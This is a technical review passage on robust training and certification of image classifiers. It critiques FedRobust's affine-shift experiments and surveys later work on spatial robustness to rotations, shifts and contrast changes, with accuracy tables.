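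Attacks on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks give a rough lower bound on $L$. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' tests, one such network classified 93.1% of clean pictures correctly, but only 0.2% after an attacker changed each picture by a distance of up to 0.5. A confident network has a loss and a slope near zero on the original picture, and a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ once it misclassifies the changed one. For the loss to rise that much within a distance of 0.5, its curvature must reach at least $2 \cdot 0.69/0.5^2 \approx 5.5$. If pixels in that test ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, this corresponds to 1.4 on the 2020 scale from −1 to 1. The condition for the shared map then requires a $\lambda$ of at least about 157, three times the largest value in the 2020 experiments.

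So none of the values from 0.1 to 50 guarantees concavity for a network like this. The adversary's problem may still have been concave in practice. The direction of greatest curvature differs from picture to picture, and a shared map can't align with all of them, so the curvature of the average loss may be far below $sL$. Repeated gradient computations on each device could measure this curvature, much as Sinha and colleagues did for single examples, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such measurement. They chose $\lambda$ so that the squared size of the worst-case map came closest to 10% of the average squared length of a picture, which sets the adversary's strength but doesn't ensure concavity.

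### Searching from several starting points

If $\lambda$ is too small for concavity, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum below the global one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bounded the resulting error when the loss is convex in the model. After $T$ training steps, the model's worst-case loss exceeds the optimum by at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus the average amount by which the adversary fell short of its maximum. More training doesn't reduce the second term, so reducing it requires a better search for the adversary's maximum.

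Their answer, multi-start particle ascent, shares results among the pictures in a batch.

1. Each picture starts with an altered copy identical to itself. The copies form a pool.
2. For each picture, the algorithm selects the copy in the pool with the highest loss after subtracting $\lambda$ times its squared distance from that picture.
3. It improves each selected copy by several steps of gradient ascent.
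4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, makes a final selection, and updates the model.

The earlier example with two peaks and $\lambda = 3$ shows the benefit. Ordinary ascent takes the point (−1, 1) to the lower peak, where its penalized loss is 126, and the point (1, −1) to the higher peak. Selecting from the pool instead moves the first point to the second point's destination, which raises the first point's penalized loss to 415.

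If each ascent runs until it reaches a stationary point, the copies stop changing after finitely many rounds. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that for every $\lambda > 0$, without the condition $\lambda > L/2$, the search comes arbitrarily close to the global maximum with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. The proof assumes that the data distribution can produce points anywhere, so that some examples start near every peak. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, getting examples near every peak could take an enormous batch.

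On CIFAR-10, replacing ordinary ascent with multi-start ascent raised accuracy under a strong collection of attacks from 48.9% to 54.5%, and accuracy on clean pictures from 90.1% to 91.4%. Training time rose from 1,320 to 3,612 seconds. It is doubtful that jumps between pictures produced much of the gain. By the earlier estimates, two random CIFAR-10 pictures are about 20 apart when pixels are on a scale from 0 to 1, so with $\lambda = 30$ the penalty for jumping from one to the other would be more than 10,000, while a cross-entropy loss rarely exceeds a few dozen. The longer training time suggests a simpler explanation, that repeated rounds gave the adversary more ascent steps.

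For a shared affine adversary, the analogous method would let each device try the other devices' maps as starting points. All maps start near the identity and have the same penalty for moving away from it, so switching to another device's map would not incur the large penalty of moving from one picture to another. But the devices would have to exchange their maps, which contain weighted sums of their pictures.

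### Newer federated methods

A different way to avoid ascent on a map is to turn the adversary's maximization into a minimization. Bai, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning*, give each client its own Wasserstein ball with a fixed radius $\rho_i$ and also let the adversary choose how much weight each client gets. By duality, the worst-case loss of client $i$ equals the smallest possible value of

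$$\rho_i\lambda_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \alpha_{ij},$$

where each $\alpha_{ij}$ must be at least as large as the loss at any point minus $\lambda_i$ times the distance from example $j$ to that point. The algorithm then alternates between clients, which update their worst-case losses, and the server, which updates the shared model. Bai and colleagues report convergence to the optimum for convex problems and to critical points for nonconvex ones.

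Because the method optimizes $\lambda_i$ along with the model, it enforces the chosen radius, which a fixed penalty does not. The hard part of the inner problem is now in the constraints on $\alpha_{ij}$. These constraints have simple formulas for linear models with standard losses, such as logistic regression and support vector machines. For a deep network, checking one constraint requires finding the worst point for an example, which is the same nonconcave problem as before. The adversary can also move each example separately, so the method drops the assumption that a device distorts all its pictures in the same way.

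Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, address corrupted examples, which can distort a Wasserstein ball. Their adversary can reweight a client's examples, subject to a penalty, before moving them, and a separate score lowers the loss at points that look like outliers. They prove that the distance from the optimum shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to a constant due to inexact inner maximization. But the proof requires the loss minus the score to be convex in the model and concave in the data, a stricter condition than Theorem 2 requires for FedRobust. Their logistic loss is convex in the data, so the concavity has to come from the score. In their synthetic experiment, the score grows with the squared distance from a typical example, and a high enough coefficient on the score makes the problem concave in the same way as a large $\lambda$.

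## Experiments with simulated affine shift

By the estimates above, the proofs require a larger penalty weight than any that Reisizadeh and colleagues tried, so the evidence for FedRobust comes mainly from their experiments. They trained three kinds of network (AlexNet, Inception-Net and a small ResNet) on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Ten simulated devices each held 5,000 training pictures. Another 5,000 pictures were used for validation and 5,000 for testing.

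To imitate different cameras, they passed each device's training pictures through a random map,

$$x \;\to\; (I + \tilde\Lambda)\,x + \tilde\delta,$$

where the entries of $\tilde\Lambda$ have variance $\sigma^2/d$, those of $\tilde\delta$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma = 0.01$. For CIFAR-10, the matrix moves a typical picture by 0.28 and the offset moves it by 0.55. Together they move it by about 0.62, or 2% of its length. A typical pixel changes by 1.4 of its 255 grey steps, which nobody would notice.

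Reisizadeh and colleagues measured accuracy on unchanged test pictures, under a worst-case affine map within hard limits, and under a separate worst-case change to each picture. They searched for the worst case with projected gradient descent (PGD), the stepwise search described earlier for adversarial training, using 100 steps of size 0.1. The search used the true labels of the test pictures, so the adversary fitted its map to the same pictures on which it was scored.

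FedRobust had three competitors:

- Federated averaging (FedAvg) is ordinary training, with the server averaging the devices' models. Training became unstable after reaching perfect accuracy on the training pictures, so Reisizadeh and colleagues stopped it early.
- Distributed FGM training uses the fast gradient method, which changes each training picture by a single gradient step.
- Distributed PGD training changes each picture by ten smaller steps.

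FGM and PGD training could change a picture by at most 5% of the average picture length.

### Results

Each plot shows test accuracy as one of the adversary's two limits varies and the other stays fixed. The fixed limits for CIFAR-10 are the ones that defined the norm ball earlier, and for MNIST the fixed matrix limit is 0.6 instead of 0.4. FedRobust was the most accurate method in most of these tests. The only accuracy figure in the text is FedRobust's largest gain over FedAvg, 54%, and Reisizadeh and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points. FedRobust also did better than both kinds of adversarial training. A reviewer noted that this advantage was clear for AlexNet but smaller for the other two networks.

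FedRobust did about as well as FGM and PGD training against attacks that alter each image separately, although its adversary applies one affine map to all the images on a device. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since PGD training had nearly perfect accuracy on the training images, higher than FedRobust's, but lost more accuracy on new images. They conclude that affine shifts can cover the changes that such attacks cause.

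Small batches may also contribute. FedRobust fits its map to about 50 pictures at a time. In the displacement formula derived earlier, the gradient of picture $j$ contributes to the displacement of picture $k$ with weight $x_j^\top x_k + 1$. For CIFAR-10, the weight on a picture's own gradient is about 787. The weight on another picture's gradient has a root mean square of at least 225, the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. If the gradients are equally long and unrelated, a picture's own gradient accounts for up to 20% of its squared displacement. The share would be about 0.2% if the device fitted the map to all 5,000 pictures. So a batch of 50 makes FedRobust partly a per-example method, which would help against per-example attacks. Repeating the experiment with much larger batches would test this explanation.

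### How λ was chosen

According to the June 2020 preprint, Reisizadeh and colleagues kept the one of their six values of $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac1n\sum_i \big(\|\Lambda_i^* - I\|^2 + \|\delta_i^*\|^2\big)$$

came closest to 10% of the average squared length of a picture, where $(\Lambda_i^*, \delta_i^*)$ is the worst-case map of device $i$. The main text of the published version leaves the details of the setup to an appendix.

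This rule compares quantities in different units. Rescaling the same pictures from a pixel range of 2 to 255 would multiply $\|\delta\|^2$ and the squared picture length by about 16,000 but leave $\|\Lambda - I\|^2$ unchanged, so the rule could select a different $\lambda$ for the same data. Comparing the average squared displacement, $\mathbb{E}\|(\Lambda - I)x + \delta\|^2$, with the squared picture length would avoid this problem.

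For CIFAR-10, the target is about 79. A worst-case map of this squared size has a penalty of $79\lambda$, so it must raise the loss by at least that much, which is 7.9 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3,950 at $\lambda = 50$. Cross-entropy losses never come near 3,950 in practice, so the rule favours the smallest values of $\lambda$, which are the furthest from satisfying the theorems. The preprint doesn't state which value the rule selected or how close the resulting maps came to the target.

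### Unequal adversaries

The methods compared trained against adversaries of very different strengths. The table uses the earlier estimates for CIFAR-10, where a typical image has length 28.

| Change to the pictures | Typical or largest displacement | Share of picture length |
|---|---|---|
| Random map on each training device | 0.62 | 2% |
| FGM and PGD training | 1.4 | 5% |
| Test adversary, matrix limit 0.4 and offset limit 1 | about 6 | over 20% |
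| FedRobust at the target of the λ rule, if the whole map is an offset | 8.9 | 32% |

The test adversary can therefore move images about four times as far as the perturbations used in FGM and PGD training. If FedRobust's maps were close to the target, it trained against shifts at least as large as those in the test. Its lead over adversarial training may then come from the larger size of the shifts rather than their affine form.

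A larger radius might not have helped the competitors, because an adversary that can move each picture separately by 6 might leave little to recognise. Reisizadeh and colleagues report results only for a radius of 5%, so testing this would require tuning each method's radius on the validation pictures.

The test also draws its shifts from the family that FedRobust trains on, affine maps with a small Frobenius norm. Success on this test shows that the algorithm can lower the loss it is designed to lower, and that the benefit carries over to new pictures. It is little evidence of robustness to differences between cameras, because the norm limits exclude any visible change in contrast across the whole picture. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test photographs from different devices or any other natural shift.

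The simulated devices also differ very little from one another. A random training matrix has a small spectral norm, so it stretches no direction by more than about 2%. The test adversary can put its whole 0.4 into one direction, so it can move pictures about 20 times as far as the random matrix. If the devices received their pictures at random, they had almost the same data distribution, and most of the disagreement between them was sampling noise. The experiments therefore barely test the part of the objective that penalizes real disagreement between sources.

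### The reviewers' objections

The paper's four reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published it, raised several of these problems. Two objected that the experiments used too few devices, since Reisizadeh and colleagues write that federated networks have hundreds to millions. One of the two would have preferred LEAF, a more realistic federated benchmark, to custom splits of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

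In response, Reisizadeh and colleagues added a test with 100 devices, each with 500 MNIST images and an AlexNet. FedRobust still did better than its competitors over a wide range of limits. The total was again 50,000 images, so this test shows the effect of splitting the same data among more devices. Reisizadeh and colleagues also promised an experiment on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset in LEAF, but the published paper's outline has no section for it.

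Reviewers also asked about the effect of $\tau$, the number of model updates between averages. In the main experiments the server averaged the models after every step, which took 10,000 rounds of communication. With $\tau = 5$, on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, FedRobust was slightly less robust than before and only about as good as adversarial training, though still clearly better than FedAvg. The lost advantage over adversarial training matters because this was the only test with fewer rounds of communication, which were one of the algorithm's main selling points.

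The claim that FedRobust is "four times faster" than PGD training refers to computation time for the same number of training steps. But FGM training did about as well as PGD training in these experiments and takes much less computation. It needs two forward-backward passes per model update, one for the attack and one for the model, whereas FedRobust with two ascent steps needs three. By this count, FedRobust takes about 1.5 times as long as FGM training.

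One reviewer found it suspicious that FGM training matched PGD training, because earlier research had found PGD training to be stronger. The reviewer suggested that the test attacks might be too weak to show the difference and asked for stronger ones. In some supplementary results, FGM training even did worse than FedAvg.

Reisizadeh and colleagues replied that the random maps on the devices could explain why FGM matched PGD, citing research in which FGM did as well as PGD when FGM started from a random perturbation. This explanation is doubtful. With a random start, FGM begins at a random point in the allowed region around a picture. The random map moves the picture and its allowed region together, so FGM still starts from the centre. The map is also the same for all pictures on a device and never changes during training.

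It is hard to judge from the description whether the attacks were weak. If each step had length 0.1, a hundred steps could cover a distance of 10, far more than the limits allow. But if 0.1 multiplies the raw gradient, the search may hardly move when a network is very confident, because its gradients are then close to zero. This would make FedAvg look more robust than it is, since its networks fitted the training data perfectly. A weak attack is therefore unlikely to explain FedRobust's lead over FedAvg, but it could hide differences among the robust methods.

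In response to the earlier question about using offsets alone, Reisizadeh and colleagues said that the affine model provides significant robustness compared with additive models, but they reported no experiment with shared offsets alone. FGM and PGD training are additive, but they change each picture separately and within a smaller radius, so comparing against them doesn't show how well shared offsets alone would work. We therefore don't know whether the matrix, which contains nearly all of the adversary's parameters, contributes to the results.

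When a diagonal matrix was suggested, they replied that it may not capture operations such as rotating an image. This is true, but the norm limits also exclude image rotations. The matrix for a rotation that moves most pixels is at a distance of about 78 from the identity, roughly 200 times the limit in the test.

The reviewers still disagreed after the reply. One raised the paper's score to 7, expecting the authors to add the new details to the final version. Another concluded that it combined existing ideas well for a limited kind of robustness but "does not have a key innovation". The meta-reviewer wrote that all reviewers found the paper novel and interesting, and asked Reisizadeh and colleagues to explain why the affine setting matters. In the published paper, they justify it by noting that a camera's imperfections affect all its pictures, and they suggest neural-network transformations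 as a more general model.

### Later federated comparisons

In *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022) introduced WAFL, a method that guards against all distributions in a Wasserstein ball around the clients' combined data. Like Sinha and colleagues, they replace the ball's radius with a fixed penalty per unit of squared distance, so the adversary can move each example separately. They discuss FedRobust as related work but did not run it, so their results don't show which method is better.

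They compared WAFL with FedAvg, with federated versions of PGD and single-step adversarial training, and with AFL and DRFA, two methods that give more weight to clients with high losses. Their clients differed from one another much more than the clients in the 2020 experiments did. Each of 100 MNIST clients had only two of the ten digits, and each of 20 CIFAR-10 clients had only three of the ten classes. At test time, they used PGD to attack the images of 20% to 80% of the clients, changing each pixel separately by up to a fixed amount.

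With 80% of clients under attack, WAFL kept an accuracy of over 50% on MNIST and nearly 45% on CIFAR-10, higher than any competing method. The two kinds of adversarial training came closest. AFL and DRFA did much worse, as expected, because reweighting clean images cannot produce attacked ones. Nguyen and colleagues also trained WAFL with a penalty that made its adversary as strong as those in the adversarial-training methods, a control that the 2020 comparison lacks.

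Another experiment used a natural shift in the data, with a linear classifier trained on two collections of digits and tested on a third. USPS contains scanned handwriting, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the collection left out of training.

| Method | MNIST | USPS | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, sources weighted by size | 16.1 | 59.0 | 14.1 | 29.7 |
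| FedAvg, sources weighted equally | 52.1 | 58.7 | 14.9 | 41.6 |
| DRFA | 53.0 | 61.6 | 15.1 | 43.2 |
| WAFL | 58.1 | 65.6 | 16.6 | 46.7 |

Equal weights alone raised the average by 12 points, and WAFL added another 5. But WAFL set its source weights to bring the training mixture close to the target collection, and Nguyen and colleagues tuned all the methods for their best performance on the target. A designer preparing for an unknown camera has no target data for either step. On SVHN, even WAFL's accuracy was not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

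More recent work has mostly moved to other kinds of shift. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) compares its algorithm with FedAvg, DRFA and two methods that correct for drift between clients' models, but not with FedRobust. Its 30 clients hold unaltered images but differ in how much data they have and in their class proportions, differences that an affine adversary is not designed to handle.

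*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024), which Farnia also co-authored, simulates affine shifts on a larger scale, with 1,000 clients holding 1,000 samples each. The data come from CIFAR-10, SVHN, the handwriting set EMNIST and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Each client has its own random transformation, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for CIFAR-10, five times the 2020 value of $\sigma$. Some simulations also vary the class proportions. The paper aims to guarantee how well a finished model will perform across clients, so these experiments do not test whether FedRobust produces a better model.

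No independent replication of the 2020 affine-shift experiments seems to have been published.

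## Worst-case rotations, translations and contrast changes applied to each image

Tilt is one of the most common ways two pictures of the same thing differ, but a visibly tilted photograph lies far outside the norm limits of the 2020 experiments. In a separate line of research, the adversary controls a few physical settings, such as an angle and a shift, and picks the worst values for each image.

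The six numbers of a geometric transformation fit into one matrix, which moves the pixel at $(u, v)$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & t_1 \\ c & d & t_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last column is the shift. For a rotation by $\theta$ about the centre, $a = d = \cos\theta$, $b = -\sin\theta$ and $c = \sin\theta$. Rotating by 10° and then shifting by 2 pixels along the first axis moves (10, 0) to (11.85, 1.74). This position falls between pixels, so for each pixel of the new image, software usually finds the corresponding point in the old one and averages the four pixels around it, giving more weight to the nearer ones.

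These weights depend on the transformation but not on the picture, so the new picture is $\Lambda x$ for some large matrix $\Lambda$, and the adversary chooses from a tiny family of such matrices. A norm is a poor way to limit this family. Apart from edge effects, a shift by three pixels puts $\Lambda$ no further from the identity than a shift by one, because either way each row has its 1 off the diagonal. Limits in degrees and pixels distinguish the two shifts and are easy to enforce by clipping three numbers, so there is no need to replace the limit with a penalty.

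Limiting the adversary to a few parameters also makes it harder to erase the image, which an adversary free to change every pixel could do. A 30° rotation and a small translation leave nearly all of the image in view. A contrast gain near zero could still erase it, so the lower limit on the gain must be high enough to prevent this.

### What small rotations and shifts do to a classifier

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). They compared several ways of choosing the transformation, including a grid search over five shifts along each axis and 31 angles, or 775 combinations per image. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers with standard training.

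| Transformation of each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random choice | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, rotations alone reduced accuracy to 24.7% and shifts alone to 66.2%, and combining them reduced it much further. Lost image content doesn't explain the drop. When Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every image so that no transformation could push anything out of view, the grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

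The gradient attack is surprisingly weak. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as much harm as a single randomly chosen angle and shift. Together, the steps could cross the whole allowed range twice, so a lack of distance doesn't explain the result. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where gradient ascent stops. On MNIST they found large flat regions, where it has no direction to follow. The angles that fool a classifier often form several separate intervals.

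Gradient attacks work much better on individual pixels than on these transformations. This is probably because a search over thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction that still raises the loss, while a search over three parameters gets stuck more easily at a local maximum. But with only three parameters, an attacker can try nearly every combination.

If a fraction $p$ of transformations fool the model on an image, then $k$ transformations chosen at random all fail to fool it with probability $(1-p)^k$. Ten random choices all fail 11% of the time when $p$ is 20%, but 90% of the time when $p$ is 1%. The gap between 20.1% and 2.8% on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from images where only a small fraction of transformations fool the model.

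### Training on the worst of ten

A grid search at every training step would make training hundreds of times slower. Engstrom and colleagues instead drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This worst-of-10 training needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, and takes about six times as long as ordinary training. "Worst case" in the next table means the worst transformation on the grid.

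| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| One random transformation | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |

On ImageNet, training with random transformations lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten points and barely improved worst-case accuracy. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unchanged pictures. Engstrom and colleagues also transformed each test picture at random several times and used the classifier's most frequent answer. Combining this with worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

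Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a second term to the loss. If $x'$ is the worst of $k$ transformed copies of $x$, the training loss has the form

$$\ell\big(f_w(x'), y\big) + \gamma\, D\big(f_w(x), f_w(x')\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the two predictions differ and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The first term asks for the right answer on the transformed picture, and the second asks for the same answer as before. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error under worst-case transformations by 20% in relative terms, so an error rate of 30% would fall to 24%.

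Yang and colleagues also proved that with unlimited data, robustness to a group of transformations need not reduce ordinary accuracy. If all rotated versions of an image share one label, a classifier can give them all the same answer without losing accuracy. Handwritten digits don't meet this condition under large rotations, because half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

Training on randomly transformed images remains a standard remedy. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) describes training on randomly sheared, scaled and rotated images as a baseline that is hard to beat, and also trains its own more elaborate networks on such images. But its test images are randomly transformed too, and accuracy on random transformations can be much higher than accuracy on the worst ones. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet model trained with random transformations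 scored 68.6% on random transformations and 32.9% on the worst ones.

### Robustness to pixel changes does not carry over

Adversarial training on small changes to each pixel barely helps against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues found that it raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 6.0%, while accuracy on unchanged pictures fell to 80.2%. On MNIST, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. When an attacker combined pixel changes with a rotation and a shift, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each type of attack.

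The edge of a digit is black on one side and white on the other, so moving the digit by one pixel changes some pixels by almost their full range. An adversary that can change each pixel only slightly cannot produce such an image.

Training against both pixel and spatial perturbations at once is possible but sacrifices some robustness. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between the two kinds of adversary was critical for a good balance, but its best method was still less robust than specialized models in every setting except one combined attack. A designer who expects both tilted cameras and deliberate pixel attacks therefore can't rely on training against one to protect against the other.

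### Tests on newer vision systems

Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight turn of the camera, which brings new content into one edge of the picture. A shift of a single pixel significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in models such as OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2. Networks built to be exactly insensitive to shifts still failed on 11% of images, because their guarantee assumes that whatever leaves the picture on one side re-enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss's remedy reduced failures to under 5% and lowered accuracy by 1%.

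Tests of vision-language models mostly measure whether a model can recognise a rotation, rather than whether a worst-case rotation changes its answer. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated photographs but only 85% of the rotated sketches and 70% of the rotated characters from 50 handwritten scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85%, 73% and 55%. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify how far a picture had been turned, and none could reliably tell 90° from 270°.

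A model can score poorly on these tests and still label tilted objects correctly. A classifier that ignored rotation perfectly would have discarded the information needed for RotBench. The relevant measure of robustness is still accuracy at the worst allowed angle.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, made a measurement of this kind on a system for landing aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. The adversary could roll the image by up to 30° and multiply its contrast by a factor between 0.4 and 2.5. Theau and Ducoffe counted a failure when the position was wrong by more than 1,000 metres. (The median error on unchanged images was about 200 metres.)

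Gradient attacks again did no better than random search on rotations, and did worse once contrast could vary too. This may be partly because the gradient attack needed a differentiable replacement for the solver, and that replacement made more large errors on real detections. A global search called DIRECT worked far better. It divides the range of settings into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps splitting the boxes that could contain the maximum under some assumption about how fast the error changes. Within the widest limits, it found a failure for nearly every image.

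Theau and Ducoffe report that the search narrowed the dangerous region to less than 20% of the range in ten rounds. The rest of the range is not proven safe, because DIRECT can later return to a box it has passed over. They also score a runway that the detector misses completely as an error of 5,000 metres, so some of the failures may be cases where the detector gave no position rather than a wrong one, which is a very different problem for a pilot.

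Some methods correct the image instead of retraining the model. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) generate many transformed versions of an input and keep the one that large pretrained models score as most typical. This made the image classifier CLIP and the object-outlining model SAM considerably more robust to rotations and to changes in contrast and lighting. The search adds computation to every prediction.

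### Searching the settings of a whole scene

An adversary that transforms an existing photograph can't turn a chair around to show its back. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) instead give the adversary control of a program that draws the scene from scratch. Between 13 and 69 numbers set the layout, lighting, shapes and poses, and the program also supplies the correct answer. The adversary searches for the worst scene overall rather than the worst version of each image.

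Their training method runs 16 searches in parallel. Each search draws scenes from a normal distribution over the settings, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the scenes with the largest errors. Every batch has 224 scenes from the searches and 32 random ones, and the model trains on all of them, so the search wastes no computation. The method occasionally restarts searches that find only small errors or are too close to one another.

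Nugent and Deng tested each model with six search methods, using a million scenes per method, and then with the worst scenes found for every other model. On a task that locates a person's joints, adversarial training reduced the worst error to 39 cm, from 74 cm with training on random scenes, but raised the median error from 1.6 to 2.7 cm. Across four tasks, it reduced the worst error by a factor of 2.11 on average.

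Two methods that only give more weight to the hard scenes in a random sample helped much less, with worst errors of 69 and 74 cm on the same task. This fits the earlier argument that reweighting can't emphasize a case the sample doesn't contain. In one run, the adversarial searches drew scenes from the most heavily sampled 0.1% of regions 176 times as often as random sampling would have.

The method is not yet reliable. On a task that estimates the slope of surfaces, 2 of 15 training runs ended with a worst error above 40°, while the median run's worst error was 24.5°. Other runs did fairly well on the scenes that produced those large errors, so each run seems to miss different failures. The search also found severe failures in large pretrained models. SAM 3's worst error in outlining chairs was more than 270 times its median error, and in one scene SAM 3D Body misplaced joints by an average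 of over a metre. Neither model had been trained on such drawings, and Nugent and Deng do not settle whether robustness in drawn scenes carries over to real ones.

### Certificates for a range of transformations

A grid search can find a model's failures but can't rule them out, because a failure may lie between two grid points. A certificate proves that the model classifies one picture correctly for every setting in a range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) compute such proofs for rotation, scaling, shear and translation in *Certified geometric robustness*. For a rotation, the method has four steps.

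1. Split the range of angles into short intervals, such as 1° each.
2. Rotate the picture by a few sample angles within an interval. For every pixel, draw one straight line below the sampled brightness values and another above them.
3. Move the lines outwards until they must enclose the true curve between the samples as well.
4. Follow the lines through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower limit on the score of the correct class minus that of any other class. If this limit is positive in every interval, the picture has a certificate.

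The third step uses a limit on how fast brightness can change with the angle. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.05 above its lower line at the middle of an interval, and this gap can change by at most 0.08 per degree. Half a degree away, the gap is at least 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, so the line needs no correction on an interval of 1°. On an interval of 2°, the gap could be as low as −0.03, so the line would have to move down by 0.03.

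The third step is unnecessary for contrast and brightness because the new pixel value $\alpha x + \beta$ is linear in $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The two lines therefore coincide unless the values reach black or white.

Cohen and colleagues certified 98 of 100 MNIST digits for all rotations up to 30° in either direction. Those 98 were all the digits that the network classified correctly without rotation. When they split the range into intervals of 6° instead of 1°, they certified 86. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 of 100 images correctly, and they certified 65 of those for rotations up to 10°. Their method took 0.4 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 211 seconds for an earlier method with the same precision, because they replaced an optimization for each pixel with formulas that a graphics processor evaluates for all pixels at once.

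Simpler interval methods bound each pixel's value with constants instead of sloping lines. The fastest such tool, FGV, certified only 23 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images, even when it split the range into intervals of two millionths of a degree. On networks trained specially for FGV, it did about as well as the method that uses sloping lines. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly transformed copies of an image, gives certificates that hold only with high probability.

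All of this depends on the transformation having few parameters. A range of ±30° takes 60 intervals of 1°, and Cohen and colleagues covered shifts of up to one pixel along both axes with 100 small squares. Splitting each of the six entries of a general 2 × 3 matrix into ten parts would give a million boxes, and a pixel-space matrix has 9.4 million entries, far too many to split this way. Large images are also difficult. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 18 of 100 images for rotations up to 5°, using 500 intervals per image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends this approach to changes in the camera's viewpoint.

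### Learned models of natural variation

Nobody has a formula with three parameters for snow on a road sign. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, replaces the formula with a neural network that learns the variation from examples. This generator takes a picture $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, and returns a changed version of the picture. The allowed changes are

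$$\big\{\, G\big(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\big) \;:\; \|z\| \le \delta \,\big\},$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the centre and spread of the variation that the generator considers typical for $x$. A classifier can then train on the generator's output. Robey calls this model-based training, and also tests whether a generator learned on one dataset can serve for training on another.

The same construction can be used to certify classifiers. Robey and his co-authors attach the classifier to the generator to form a single network with input $z$. The generator ends in an S-shaped function, which many verification programs can't handle exactly, so the method first encloses the curve between straight lines. If the verifier then finds a failure that the true curve rules out, the method adds a bent line that excludes it and tries again. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified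 MNIST digits received a certificate within 20 minutes each, for classifiers with ordinary training.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

Because $\delta$ is a radius in the generator's own coordinates and not an angle, the same $\delta$ can mean a mild change in one row and a strong one in another. The rows therefore don't show which change is most dangerous, despite the fall from 76 to 4 under shear. A digit without a certificate may still be safe. The average solving time for shear rose from 21 to 103 seconds between the first two columns, which suggests that some certificates are missing because the proof is difficult.

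Robey also compared training methods under shear, using 500 digits for each method. At $\delta = 0.1$, the share of digits with a certificate was 62.4% after ordinary training, 73.8% after adversarial training on pixels and 86.6% after model-based training, which uses the generator's output. Model-based training also raised accuracy on sheared digits from 71.6% to 96.5%, while accuracy on unchanged digits fell only from 97.9% to 97.2%. Invariant risk minimization had nearly the same accuracy on sheared digits as adversarial training, 78.7% against 79.5%, but a certified share of only 37.0%, so methods with similar average accuracy under a shift can differ widely in the worst case.

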